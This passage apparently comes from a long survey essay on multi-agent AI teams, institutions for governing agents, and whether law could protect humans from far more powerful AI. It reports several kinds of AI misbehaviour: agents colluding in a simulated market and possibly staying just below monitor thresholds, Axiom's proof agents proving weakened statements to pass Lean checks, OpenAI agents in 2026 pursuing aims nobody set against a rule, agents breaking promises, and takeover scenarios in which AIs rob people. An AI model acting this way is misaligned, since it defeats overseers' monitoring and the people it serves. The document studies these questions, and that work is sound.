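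Teams also tended to do worse than a lone agent on tasks that the lone agent already completed more than about 45% of the time. If this pattern holds, teamwork mainly helps agents that are struggling, and better models will need it less for any given task. But people will also give better models harder tasks, on which teams may again be worthwhile. The 45% figure is only a rough guide because the statistical model behind it explained 37% of the variation in performance, although it did pick the best structure for 87% of the cases held back for testing.

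Hierarchy had a clearer benefit. Agents working separately multiplied errors by 17.2, because nothing stopped one agent's mistake from reaching the final result. A lead agent cut that factor to 4.4, more by checking the other agents' work than by giving them orders.

Teams of AI models usually use more computation than a single model. Anthropic reported that its research system, a lead Claude Opus 4 with several Claude Sonnet 4 assistants, outperformed a lone Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal test. The company says the advantage was greatest on questions that lead in several independent directions, and it compares the system to human societies, whose abilities have grown far faster than those of their members. But Anthropic also reported a fifteenfold increase in token use, which Kim, Gu and colleagues cite, so some of the improvement may have come from using more tokens rather than from better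 organization.

Adding agents also increases how much they need to communicate. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the computer scientist Fred Brooks warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that a group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. Eight workers make 28 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds a similar pattern among agents that build web applications. As the team grew, the number of tokens each agent used fell until there were about eight agents, then rose. A larger team might still produce a better application, which token counts don't measure. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends that designers study how firms grow, since firms also save money by getting bigger until the added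 cost of running them cancels the savings.

### How teams of agents fail

Many teams of agents fail while they are still too small for such overhead to dominate. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examined seven popular systems for running these teams. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents' failures, the study covered more than 200 tasks and often found hardly any gain over a single agent. About 42% of the failures came from poor design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from breakdowns between agents, such as failing to pass on information or working from conflicting assumptions. The rest came from poor checking or stopping too early. Better instructions were not enough to fix these problems.

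The problems on this list are familiar from human organizations. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the study's conclusion that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also says that AI teams often fail in the same ways as human teams, and that these failures can be more common in AI teams because agents think differently from people.

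Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, found that when its coding agents had no structure, they avoided conflict by making small, safe changes, and none of them took on the difficult parts of the project. Many offices have the same problem, and Cursor responded with a conventional remedy, which was to create separate roles. A planner set out the approach, an executor took responsibility for completing it, workers carried out individual tasks, and a judge reviewed progress.

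In 2025, Walden Yan of Cognition, which also makes coding agents, advised against building teams of agents because he had found that agents working in parallel made conflicting choices about style and design. In *Multi-Agents* (2026), he reports that some teams now work well, but mostly those in which several agents contribute ideas and only one writes the code. Both companies sell coding agents, and neither account is a controlled experiment, but both agree with Kim, Gu and colleagues that work with many interlocking parts is hard to divide among agents.

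### Debate against voting

Researchers often have several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own for a few rounds. The majority answer becomes the final one, which is usually better than a single copy's answer. But the improvement could come from the discussion or simply from having several answers to choose from.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) separates these explanations by letting copies vote without talking, and concludes that voting accounts for most of the gain. Voting raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 72.1% to 76.9% for one small Qwen model and from 62.0% to 72.4% for a second model. The Qwen model's improvement on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.7 to 17.6 points. As with identical reviewers, voting can't remove mistakes that every copy makes.

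Copies of one model that have read the same question have no private knowledge to share in a debate, unlike jurors with different backgrounds. Designers could change this by giving each copy different documents or tools, and debate might then work better than a vote.

Discussion can also make a group's answers worse. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed discussions on subjects that included medicine, finance and ethics. Most failures came from how the agents reached agreement or handled errors, rather than from isolated mistakes in the first round. Many appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers. Some groups agreed too early, and others talked a member out of a correct answer, which shows that AI agents, like people, can conform to a group. Because the sample contains only failures, it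 can't be used to estimate how often debate goes wrong.

*Minority Sentinel* (2026) proposes a separate program that decides when to overturn a vote, for cases where the majority outvotes the one agent that is right. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) combines voting with debate by telling every agent how the previous round's vote went. This may help small models that struggle to work out where the group agrees, but it also tells a lone dissenter that it is outnumbered. Pitre and colleagues recommend almost the opposite emphasis, with special protection for minority views and a check for errors before the group settles on an answer.

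### The proof projects of 2026

Teams of agents have completed work much larger than any benchmark task. Two projects translated famous human proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2). The company Axiom Math translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry.

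Anthropic reports that the agents on the Fermat project made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating effectively. They recovered after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of every statement they need to prove and how the statements depend on each other. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind Prove2Me, says the platform organizes such projects into "missions" that people and agents can work on in parallel. An agent could consult the graph to choose its next job instead of remembering the whole plan. In 11 days, dozens of agents proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean.

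Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account that often reads like a research group's diary. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before others tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones this way. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's approach, and the second agent checked the objection and dropped its plan. The next day, an agent checked a colleague's estimate that a lemma would take days and found that the lemma depended on a result expected to take months. People commented on priorities and offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem.

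Axiom's staff were more involved. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes engineers and mathematicians who directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project's page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, 2026), names 31 contributors, most of them in engineering roles.

*数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, gives the fullest description of how they worked. Staff drew up a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, which agents claimed from a shared list. Some agents broke theorems into parts, some searched for existing results, some wrote proofs, and others reviewed statements or merged the code. An agent that needed an unproved result could pass the job of proving it to another agent.

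On 13 October dozens of agents wrote code all day and finished only one milestone task. The remaining tasks were so large that the agents couldn't tell how much progress each new proof made. Axiom divided the work into smaller pieces and required agents to explain how the pieces would fit together. When agents found a gap in a proof from 1986, the company consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification. A theory Solomon had published in 1976 suggested a way around the gap.

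In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described a second attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, with 1,000 agents and a newer model. This time the agents had no Prove2Me and no researcher to steer them. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, and they shared notes and claimed tasks through an ordinary database.

| | Fermat, August | Simple groups, October | Fermat, second attempt |
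|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 24 days | 28.7 hours |
| People during the run | Occasional remarks on priorities | Coordinated the work and handled major obstacles | None steering |
| Dividing the work | Any agent could split a statement | Staff made the plan, agents split tasks further | Lead agent |
| Shared record | Graph of statements | Task list and code repository | Database and code repository |

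Task lists, referees, project managers and a head office have obvious human precedents. The referees had a much easier job than human ones, however, because Lean checks every proof. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original classification over several decades, and each had to trust many results that they couldn't check. With Lean, an agent can build on the work of a thousand others without knowing whether any of them is careful, so reputation, which human science relies on heavily, was hardly necessary.

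Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not that it answers the right question. According to 机器之心, Axiom's agents repeatedly added an unproved assumption to a statement and then proved the easier version. Lean accepted these proofs, and Axiom later had to delete tens of thousands of lines that relied on them. The project therefore still needed people or agents to review what others had claimed, as a human organization would. Most human work, such as running a hospital, has no counterpart to Lean, so the successes with Lean may be weak evidence of how well teams of agents would do such work.

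None of the projects compared its team with a single agent, but speed alone is a strong reason to use many agents. The first Fermat project produced about six billion tokens, which would have taken one agent almost two years at 100 tokens a second. This benefit doesn't depend on human psychology, and even a much more capable system might divide its work to finish sooner. Specialization mattered less than it does among people. In the Fermat projects, the agents in each team ran on the same model, so a prover could become a referee without retraining.

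The second Fermat attempt used a third as many tokens as the first and produced a proof one-seventh as long. This may be partly because a better model no longer needed a specially designed form of organization, as Sutton's bitter lesson would predict. But the agents also started with 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas that the first project had proved, so they inherited much of the planning that the earliest teams had failed at. Anthropic also chose the hierarchy of one lead and 999 helpers in advance, so nobody knows whether the agents would have organized themselves that way or done better with an arrangement that no human organization uses.

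## Whether institutions keep groups of AI agents in line

A thousand agents that can prove Fermat's Last Theorem in little more than a day could be just as productive at work that nobody wants. Proofs and benchmarks measure what a group can do, so other evidence is needed to show whether it does what people want, which Törnberg insists is a separate question.

People who favour human institutions as a model can point to the OpenAI agents of July 2026. By Törnberg's account, these agents formed their own conventions and division of labour and pursued aims that nobody had set. Supporters can argue that agents will apparently form a social order whether or not anyone designs one, so it is better to design it. Critics can reply that the agents already had a rule, to work separately, and that getting organized made them better at breaking it. This one incident can't show which side is right, because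 nobody ran a similar group under other rules.

### Seven principles and a journal

Törnberg draws on studies of how scientists catch errors, how organizations divide work and how communities manage shared resources. The studies of shared resources build mostly on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities can sustain cooperation with rules on membership, monitoring and penalties. He derives seven principles for groups of AI agents and illustrates them with scientific publishing.

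| Principle | Human practice behind it | How it could fail among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Those who benefit must contribute | Scientists review one another's papers | Agents write careless reviews, or trade favourable ones, to earn the right to publish |
| Authority must answer for its decisions | Officials give reasons and hear appeals | Editors who earn their posts by past scores reward conformity, and a few of them gather most of the power |
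| Different jobs stay separate | Organizations divide work among departments | The separate parts stop coordinating |
| Judgments stay independent | Rival schools of thought test each other's claims | Agents under different names run on one model and share its errors |
| Criticism leads to correction | Scientists repeat experiments and dispute published results | Agents flood the record with pointless or self-serving challenges |
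| People set the aims and agents choose the methods | Public funders set research priorities | Agents chase whatever the funder measures and neglect unexpected discoveries |
| Rules change with experience | Governments try out reforms and evaluate them | Agents develop informal habits that get around the rules |

Peer review is an example of a practice that can stop working when AI agents take part. Scientists review papers partly out of professional duty, and the time it takes to write a paper limits how many need review. An agent has no such duty and can write papers far faster than anyone can check them. Törnberg suggests that whoever operates an agent should earn credits by reviewing and spend them on submissions. Credits give agents a reason to review, but also to review as quickly as the journal allows, so he would have other reviewers check the reviews.

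He would drop the human practice of choosing papers for importance as well as soundness, which journals adopted partly because they had limited space. A journal for AI agents could publish every sound paper and decide separately which ones deserve attention, which would give replications and negative results a better chance of being published.

Törnberg doesn't assume any of this will work. It is hard to tell what courts contribute by comparing two countries, because countries with different courts also differ in wealth, history and population. With AI agents, researchers can give matched groups the same model, tasks and budget, change one rule, and repeat the comparison many times. For example, agents in one group might have to review in order to publish, while those in another review voluntarily. The researchers could count how many planted errors each group catches and separately measure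 whether it keeps to its authorized aims.

He offers MoltJournal, an online journal for AI research agents, as a test bed. It applies five of the seven principles and logs every decision publicly. He declares a competing interest because he designed the journal and runs it, though not for profit. He reports no results from it, so the seven principles are still hypotheses.

### Two bolder blueprints

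*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) proposes a full design for an economy inside a single AI system. Chai compares the usual method, correcting a model's answers, to keeping order in a city without property rights by having police supervise every transaction. Chai would divide the system into five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation. Each would have something like a property right in its share of the computing power, and would gain more by performing well and lose some when it damaged the others' work.

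Suppose the exploration module makes up a plausible answer to a hard question. The knowledge module detects a conflict with its records, the rules module flags the answer, and both penalize it. The penalties make fabrication a worse option than working out the truth. The modules check one another somewhat as Madison's branches of government do.

Chai supports this with argument and analogy but gives no experiment. The weakest step is the claim that a system that learns to fabricate destroys its own ability to think. That would be true of a system that believed its fabrications, but one that lied to users while keeping accurate private records would stay well informed. To deter deliberate lies, the designers would have to add a penalty for deceiving users, which brings back some of the policing that Chai hoped to reduce. Chai concedes that the modules might settle on bland, noncommittal answers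 because these take the least effort, and that people would still have to choose the values and monitor the system permanently.

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) proposes institutions for whole societies of agents on the open internet. It draws on the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who thought that every viable society must secure resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. The paper divides each of these functions into the same four parts and assigns an institution to each of the resulting sixteen. The institutions include a legislature, courts, a body that certifies agents' skills, and a counterpart of the family, in which an owner trains an agent before releasing it.

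Ruan checked this plan against OpenClaw, a widely used framework for running AI agents, and the services around it. At most 19% of the 64 yes-or-no items, four for each institution, were present, and other scoring assumptions gave figures from 17% to 30%. The audit shows that OpenClaw lacks most of what Parsons's theory lists, but it can't show that a society of agents needs those things.

Ruan accepts this limit, calling the claim that all sixteen institutions are necessary a design recommendation and not "an empirically validated law". Ruan also writes that a society of agents that stayed cooperative and aligned with fewer than eight of the institutions would count against the claim. Testing this would require comparisons of the kind Törnberg proposes. Ruan expects deceptive agents to treat institutions as obstacles to get around, so each of the sixteen would still need to be designed to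 withstand such agents.

### Fines in a simulated market

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, share Chai's doubts about training but would put the incentives outside the agents. They argue that a model may emerge from training with aims its developers never intended, and may ignore written principles that conflict with those aims. Agents that behave well alone may also collude when they interact. They therefore want public rules, monitoring and penalties that make obedience each agent's best option, whatever the agent is like inside.

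*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, tested this idea on a simulated market. Two AI agents each ran a firm that could make two products, and each firm could make a different one more cheaply. Every round the agents chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total output rose. The agents couldn't send each other messages, and nobody told them to collude.

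The experiment follows an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms could each make two products. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product was different for each firm. A product's price was 100 minus half its total output. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, both products sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it can sell 60 units at 70 and earn 1,800. Either firm could earn an extra 200 that round by entering the other's market, so staying out is a form of cooperation. It comes at the expense of customers, who pay more and have only one supplier for each product.

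Some pairs of agents played without rules, and others had a written ban on collusion in every prompt. For the rest, a simple program monitored output and market shares for signs of collusion, and another applied a published scale of penalties: a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, then temporary suspension from the market. Firms that returned to competing could earn credits towards lower fines. Every round, the agents received a notice stating their current standing and how to improve it.

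In theory, the penalties deter collusion if

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*,

where *p* is the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty, *S* is what the penalty costs the firm, and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding. In the example above, collusion adds about 356 a round. If a penalty were as likely as not, it would have to cost the firm at least about 711. Nothing in the formula requires the firm to have a conscience.

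The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). The score depended on how much each firm specialized and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with the competitive outcome. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against the other two, for a total of six pairings and 90 runs under each set of rules.

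| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% of runs | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% of runs | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Penalties lowered the average collusion score in all six pairings. The written ban made no reliable difference, and two GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). The ban was placed in a prompt, so this result is weak evidence about a constitution that a company uses to train a model, as Anthropic does with Claude.

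Although the agents could read the scale of penalties, the program still took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It checked for the same two signs of collusion that the researchers used for their score, so some firms may have learned to stay just below its thresholds without really competing. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds. But profits also fell, from about 79,800 to 66,800 per run, which suggests real competition, though the fines account for some of the fall.

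Enforcement was also easier in this market than in real ones, because the software that ran the market collected the fines. A firm couldn't hide its profits, bribe the monitor or move abroad. The experiment is good evidence that penalties can discipline profit-seeking agents that can't escape them, but it doesn't show whether penalties would work on agents clever enough to escape.

### From a shared lake to written laws

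Researchers had asked whether AI agents could restrain themselves before anyone fined them for collusion. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation of the kind of problem Ostrom studied. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, so the agents can take 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends.

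The researchers tested 15 models on this lake and on two equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full twelve months in 53.3% of runs, and most models never did. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. A prompt that asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did also helped. But when a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell to 33.3%. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the models' inability to work out how their catches would affect the stock later.

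The agents in GovSim could make promises but had no way to enforce them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) gave agents in a similar fishery the power to make binding laws. The agents wrote each law as a short computer program, previewed its effects and voted on it. A law that passed took effect automatically and could cap catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round, and any agent that ran out of savings dropped out for good.

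When the lake could feed everyone, the share of communities that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%. Self-government may not have caused this rise, which was small enough to be chance after correction for the number of comparisons Rehm made. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five, the share rose from zero to 2.5%, or one run in 40.

The agents recognized what would save the group but rarely voted for it. In Rehm's main runs, laws to expel a named member were the second most common kind of proposal, but only 1.6% of them passed. Rehm then had agents vote on several versions of one expulsion law. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would be expelled immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Showing voters the full program barely narrowed this gap. Adding one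 sentence to the prompt could raise the share of agents who voted for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

Human legislatures also pass cuts more easily when the cuts start years later and nobody knows whom they will hurt. But one sentence swung the agents' vote by nearly 90 points, so whoever words the ballot largely decides the result. A reserve of 100 units in the common treasury helped more than any change in wording. With something to share, agents rarely had to decide whom to expel, and the proportion of communities that survived in the shrunken lake rose from 2.5% to 27.5%. In ten of the eleven that survived, all five members did.

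### The same rule with different models

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) comes closest so far to the matched groups that Törnberg proposes. In each game, three agents hold resources and must together contribute a certain amount. If they fall short, a rule decides who is eliminated. It might be the poorest agent, the richest, one picked at random or one the agents vote for, or the rule might spare everyone until the last round and then eliminate all three. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models, changing only this rule and keeping the agents, the task and the rest of the prompt the same.

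Changing the rule changed the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of this effect is mechanical, because the rules differ in how many agents a single failure removes, and even simulated players programmed to cooperate did much worse under some rules. The differences between models are more informative. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 9% of its agents under that rule, and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost 58%. A regulator who approved a rule after testing it on one model could make matters worse by applying it to another.

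The rule's wording mattered here too. When it said the poorest agent would be eliminated, groups of GPT-5.1 agents eliminated that agent in 81% of games. When it didn't say who would be eliminated, they did so in 22% of games, even though the payoffs were the same. Some agents reasoned openly that giving nothing would keep another agent poorest. Not naming the agent helped only for a while, because agents that played repeatedly worked out the rule from who had disappeared.

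AI models differ in how much they cooperate even without rules. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a game of shared contributions in which, with no manager and no communication, groups of Claude agents cooperated 100% of the time, Grok agents 16% of the time, and Qwen agents never. Once they could talk, the Qwen agents made 143 explicit promises and broke about one in eight. An institution may therefore look effective with Claude agents only because they would have cooperated without it.

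Reputation has done poorly at keeping agents cooperating. *CoopEval* (2026) found that letting agents see one another's past conduct promoted cooperation significantly less than having the same agents meet repeatedly. Agents even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record. Contracts did better. When agents could propose contracts and vote on them, one well-designed proposal was often enough to make cooperation the sensible choice for every agent.

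Punishment also has a mixed record. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested their own enforcement software in a simulated town and found that penalties did not change how the penalized agents behaved. One agent, instructed to stir up conflict, committed most of the offences. This is compatible with the market experiment, since a fine takes away what a profit-seeking firm wants, whereas an agent like this one may welcome more conflict. Designers who rely on penalties therefore need to know what their agents want, knowledge that Pierucci and colleagues had hoped to make unnecessary.

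Even results that match human behaviour need careful interpretation. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared AI agents with people who had played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in a large network. In both populations, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, but the individual agents varied less than the people did and followed different rules for when to cooperate. A new institution that works by persuading a stubborn minority, for example, might therefore affect the two populations quite differently. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) adds that a model told it is playing a public goods game was probably trained on text about such games, so its choices may reflect that text more than what it would do with real money or a real fishery.

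An institution that did control its agents would still serve whatever purpose its owners gave it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system can faithfully serve an organization whose goals conflict with what people value. A user of a social network may want meaningful friendships, which the network's software records as engagement, its managers as daily users and its investors as quarterly revenue. Agents could raise that revenue without breaking a rule and still leave the user without those friendships. Törnberg wants people to keep deciding what groups of agents are for, and to be accountable to everyone those decisions affect. His experiments could show whether agents stick to the aims they are given but, as he says, not whether those aims are legitimate.

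## Whether law can protect people from far more powerful AI

Firms in the simulated market of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could not escape fines, but a superintelligence might refuse to pay them. Law has always had to cover people of unequal strength, but two philosophers who studied its origins believed that it works only if nobody is much stronger than everyone else.

### Justice between unequals

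Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), started from the claim that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but even the weakest "has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Nobody is safe, so everyone has a motive to strike first. The same danger also gives people a reason to make peace by each giving up the liberty to harm others, as long as the others do too. Hobbes expected people to keep such promises only if some common power could punish those who broke them.

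Someone nobody could threaten would have no reason to join this bargain. Hobbes saw this, and later in the book he bases God's right to rule on God's irresistible power.

David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), argued that people respect property only because the practice is useful. Nobody would bother with it in a land of unlimited plenty, or let it stop them from grabbing a plank after a shipwreck. He then imagined creatures who lived among people and could reason, but were too weak in body and mind to ever make anyone feel their resentment. Kindness would oblige people to treat them gently, but justice would not, and the creatures could own nothing: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Hume thought animals were plainly in this position. People living beside a superintelligence might be in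 the same position.

Hume next wrote that Europeans had imagined themselves so superior to American Indians that they threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. In many nations, he added, men had reduced women to something like slavery and were strong enough to keep them there as long as the men stayed united. But women could usually "break the confederacy" by winning some of the men over. A weak group may therefore be safe if the strong are divided. The masters of Hume's imaginary creatures never quarrel with one another, and he didn't ask what would happen if they needed property law among themselves.

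### Retirees in a rich country

Robin Hanson argues that law could protect people from far more powerful AI. In 2009 he asked his undergraduates what sort of robots they would like the future to contain, and most wanted weak, short-lived ones that would stay below people in status. A group of experts he met at about the same time wanted robots with the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point. People who have to move abroad look for a country where they can prosper without fear of robbery, not one whose citizens give the right answers to surveys about values. Once AI far surpasses humans, he argued, humans will be like retirees choosing a country. They will have little to sell, so they will need neighbours who respect their savings, and they can expect this if the neighbours use the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

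In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson replied to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that people might not survive an AI that valued science but was indifferent to them. Hanson saw this as the ordinary fear of foreigners. Strangers once had good reason to kill one another on sight, he argued, but people have since developed contracts, courts and treaties, which work between parties who share hardly any values as long as each knows what to expect of the other. His claim was that the obsession with values distracts people from better precautions, not that AI was harmless or that its values made no difference. He advised that people and AIs live intermingled and use the same institutions between the two groups as within each.

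The retirees could be very well off. If people kept only 1% of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, they would own ten times as much as the whole world does today. They might still lose some things they cared about, because richer neighbours could outbid them for anything in limited supply, such as a house by the sea.

### Why trade is not enough

AIs could gain from trading with people even if they were better at making everything, but that would not necessarily keep people safe. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 units of food or 10 tools, while a person can make one unit of food or one tool. To make a tool, the AI gives up 10 units of food it could have made, while the person gives up only one. Both therefore gain if the AI gives the person more than one but fewer than 10 units of food for a tool. If it gives 5, the AI ends up 5 units better off and the person 4 better off.

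Economists call this comparative advantage, and it holds no matter how far ahead the AI is. But it does not guarantee that anyone can earn a living. Suppose the land that houses and feeds the person would yield the AI 12 units of food in that hour. The rent will then be about 12, and no AI will pay the person as much as 10, so the person cannot cover the rent. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but Hanson notes that the work of most of them was no longer worth what it cost to keep them.

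A person who owns the land is much better off than a horse. They can keep living there, or rent out part of it and use the income to buy food. But an AI that could seize the land without consequences would gain 12 units an hour and lose less than 9 by ending the trade, even if the person had been working for almost nothing. The person's safety then depends on somebody enforcing their title to the land.

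Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, want to give AIs the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Without such rights, they argue from game theory, people and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disabling the other first. Rights would make peace more profitable by allowing trade. In the example, this works while the land is worth less to the AI than trade is. An AI gaining 5 units an hour from the person's tools would lose by taking land that yielded 4, but it would gain by taking land that yielded 12, so trade would no longer keep the peace.

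### When robbing people would pay

Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research project AI Impacts, doubted Hanson's claim at first and then partly changed her mind. She first considered a case with one AI and one person. The AI does better by robbing the person if the property, minus the cost of stealing it, is worth more to the AI than anything the person would produce with it. In the example, this would be true even at the lowest wage if the theft cost less than about 3 units an hour.

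Robbing a weaker agent is riskier when there are many agents. Grace described law as an advance commitment by a very large group to take the victim's side whenever someone stronger attacks. Anyone who wants to rob a minority then has to secretly win over members who hold most of the group's power, and each person they approach may report them. If the plot succeeds, the robbers belong to a smaller group that has learned that robbery works, and many of them could be the next victims.

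A simple example shows how strong this second deterrent could be. Ten AIs own 100 units of wealth each, and people own 50 in total. If the AIs robbed people and split the proceeds equally, each would gain 5 units. But if the robbery also raised each AI's risk of later losing everything by 5 percentage points, each would lose 5.25 units on average, slightly more than it gained. If people owned only one unit in total, an added risk of one in a thousand would be enough to outweigh the gain. The poorer people became relative to AIs, the less AIs would gain by robbing them, so even a small fear of the precedent might protect people.

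Neither deterrent requires human feelings. But people also obey the law out of compassion and conformity, which AIs may lack, and it is hard to tell how much of people's obedience these motives explain. Grace looked for groups that get little compassion, such as criminals and hated minorities. Her impression was that law gave even them some protection, though she said she had not looked into it extensively.

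She identified two things that would weaken the protection. The first is concentration of power, because three AIs that together were as powerful as everyone else could conspire far more easily than millions could. Having many powerless people would not weaken the protection as long as there were also many powerful agents. The second is an obvious line between those who would be robbed and those who would not. If everyone can see where the robbery will stop, those on the safe side need not fear the precedent, and each can expect the others to join in. She therefore agreed with Hanson that people should avoid separate laws for humans and AIs.

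Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* relies even more heavily on the fear of precedent. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. He notes that the other 49 American states could easily win a war against Alaska, yet they don't amend the constitution and divide up its wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion. He thinks this is mainly because everyone else would wonder whether they were next and would stop working and investing. He argues that AIs with their own property would have the same worry about robbing people, even if they no longer wanted to hire anyone. He also expects companies to take more care over alignment if they have to persuade their AIs to pay back the cost of training them.

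In *48*, an episode of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan (2026) asked Assadi why AIs that still did useful work should see a threat in the robbery of people who did none. Assadi answered that each generation of AIs will become obsolete while still owning its savings, so a rule that allowed robbing the useless would be bad for anyone who expects to stop working. This is a good answer if AI keeps improving and old systems cannot upgrade themselves. Filan thought upgrades would probably be easier for AIs than for people, which would leave only people at risk of being robbed.

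Filan also argued that if fear of setting a bad precedent protected weaker creatures, people who worry about AI would have stopped eating pigs to avoid showing AIs how the strong treat the weak, but most haven't. Assadi replied that until recently hardly anyone had thought about AI, and that animals don't respect one another's lives or property either. He added that perhaps he should go back to being a vegetarian.

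### Whom the law has protected

The same reasoning applies to people, so we can test it against history. If it is right, the law has protected weak people best where powerful people would have felt endangered by an exception to it.

Retirees own a great deal and produce little, yet workers do not band together to take their savings, partly because most workers expect to grow old themselves. But retirees also vote and have children who love them, so law alone may not explain their safety. Small shareholders are a better test because few people care what happens to them. Someone with ten shares in an oil company has no power over its managers, but where courts are strong, managers usually pay that person the same dividend per share as everyone else. Bigger investors want courts to enforce this because managers could cheat them in the same way. In Russia in the 1990s, where courts were weak,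 managers of some oil companies issued huge numbers of new shares to their allies, which reduced outsiders' stakes to almost nothing.

Assadi thinks a shared legal system usually protects the weaker side, and he attributes most exceptions to irrational ideology. But the exceptions are serious. German Jews had lived under the same property law as their neighbours for generations. In April 1938 the government ordered them to register any assets worth more than 5,000 Reichsmarks, and it then used the registers to seize their property. In 1942 the United States forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, into camps, and many lost their farms and businesses. Other Americans kept investing because they could see that the government had chosen its victims by ancestry and that they themselves were safe.

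Assadi points out that conquerors seldom took everything. Some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule, and an adviser named Yelü Chucai is said to have persuaded the Mongols not to turn northern China into pasture by explaining how much they could collect in taxes. But conquered peoples did worst where the conquerors had no use for them, and these examples are better evidence that being useful protected people than that law did.

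A favorable court ruling did not protect the Cherokee. They took up settled farming and adopted a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court held that the state of Georgia had no authority over their land. President Andrew Jackson's government did not enforce the ruling, and in 1838 soldiers drove the Cherokee west. Thousands died. Assadi argues that removing them was foolish even from a selfish point of view, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers. He may be right, but the settlers kept the land and the country still grew rich.

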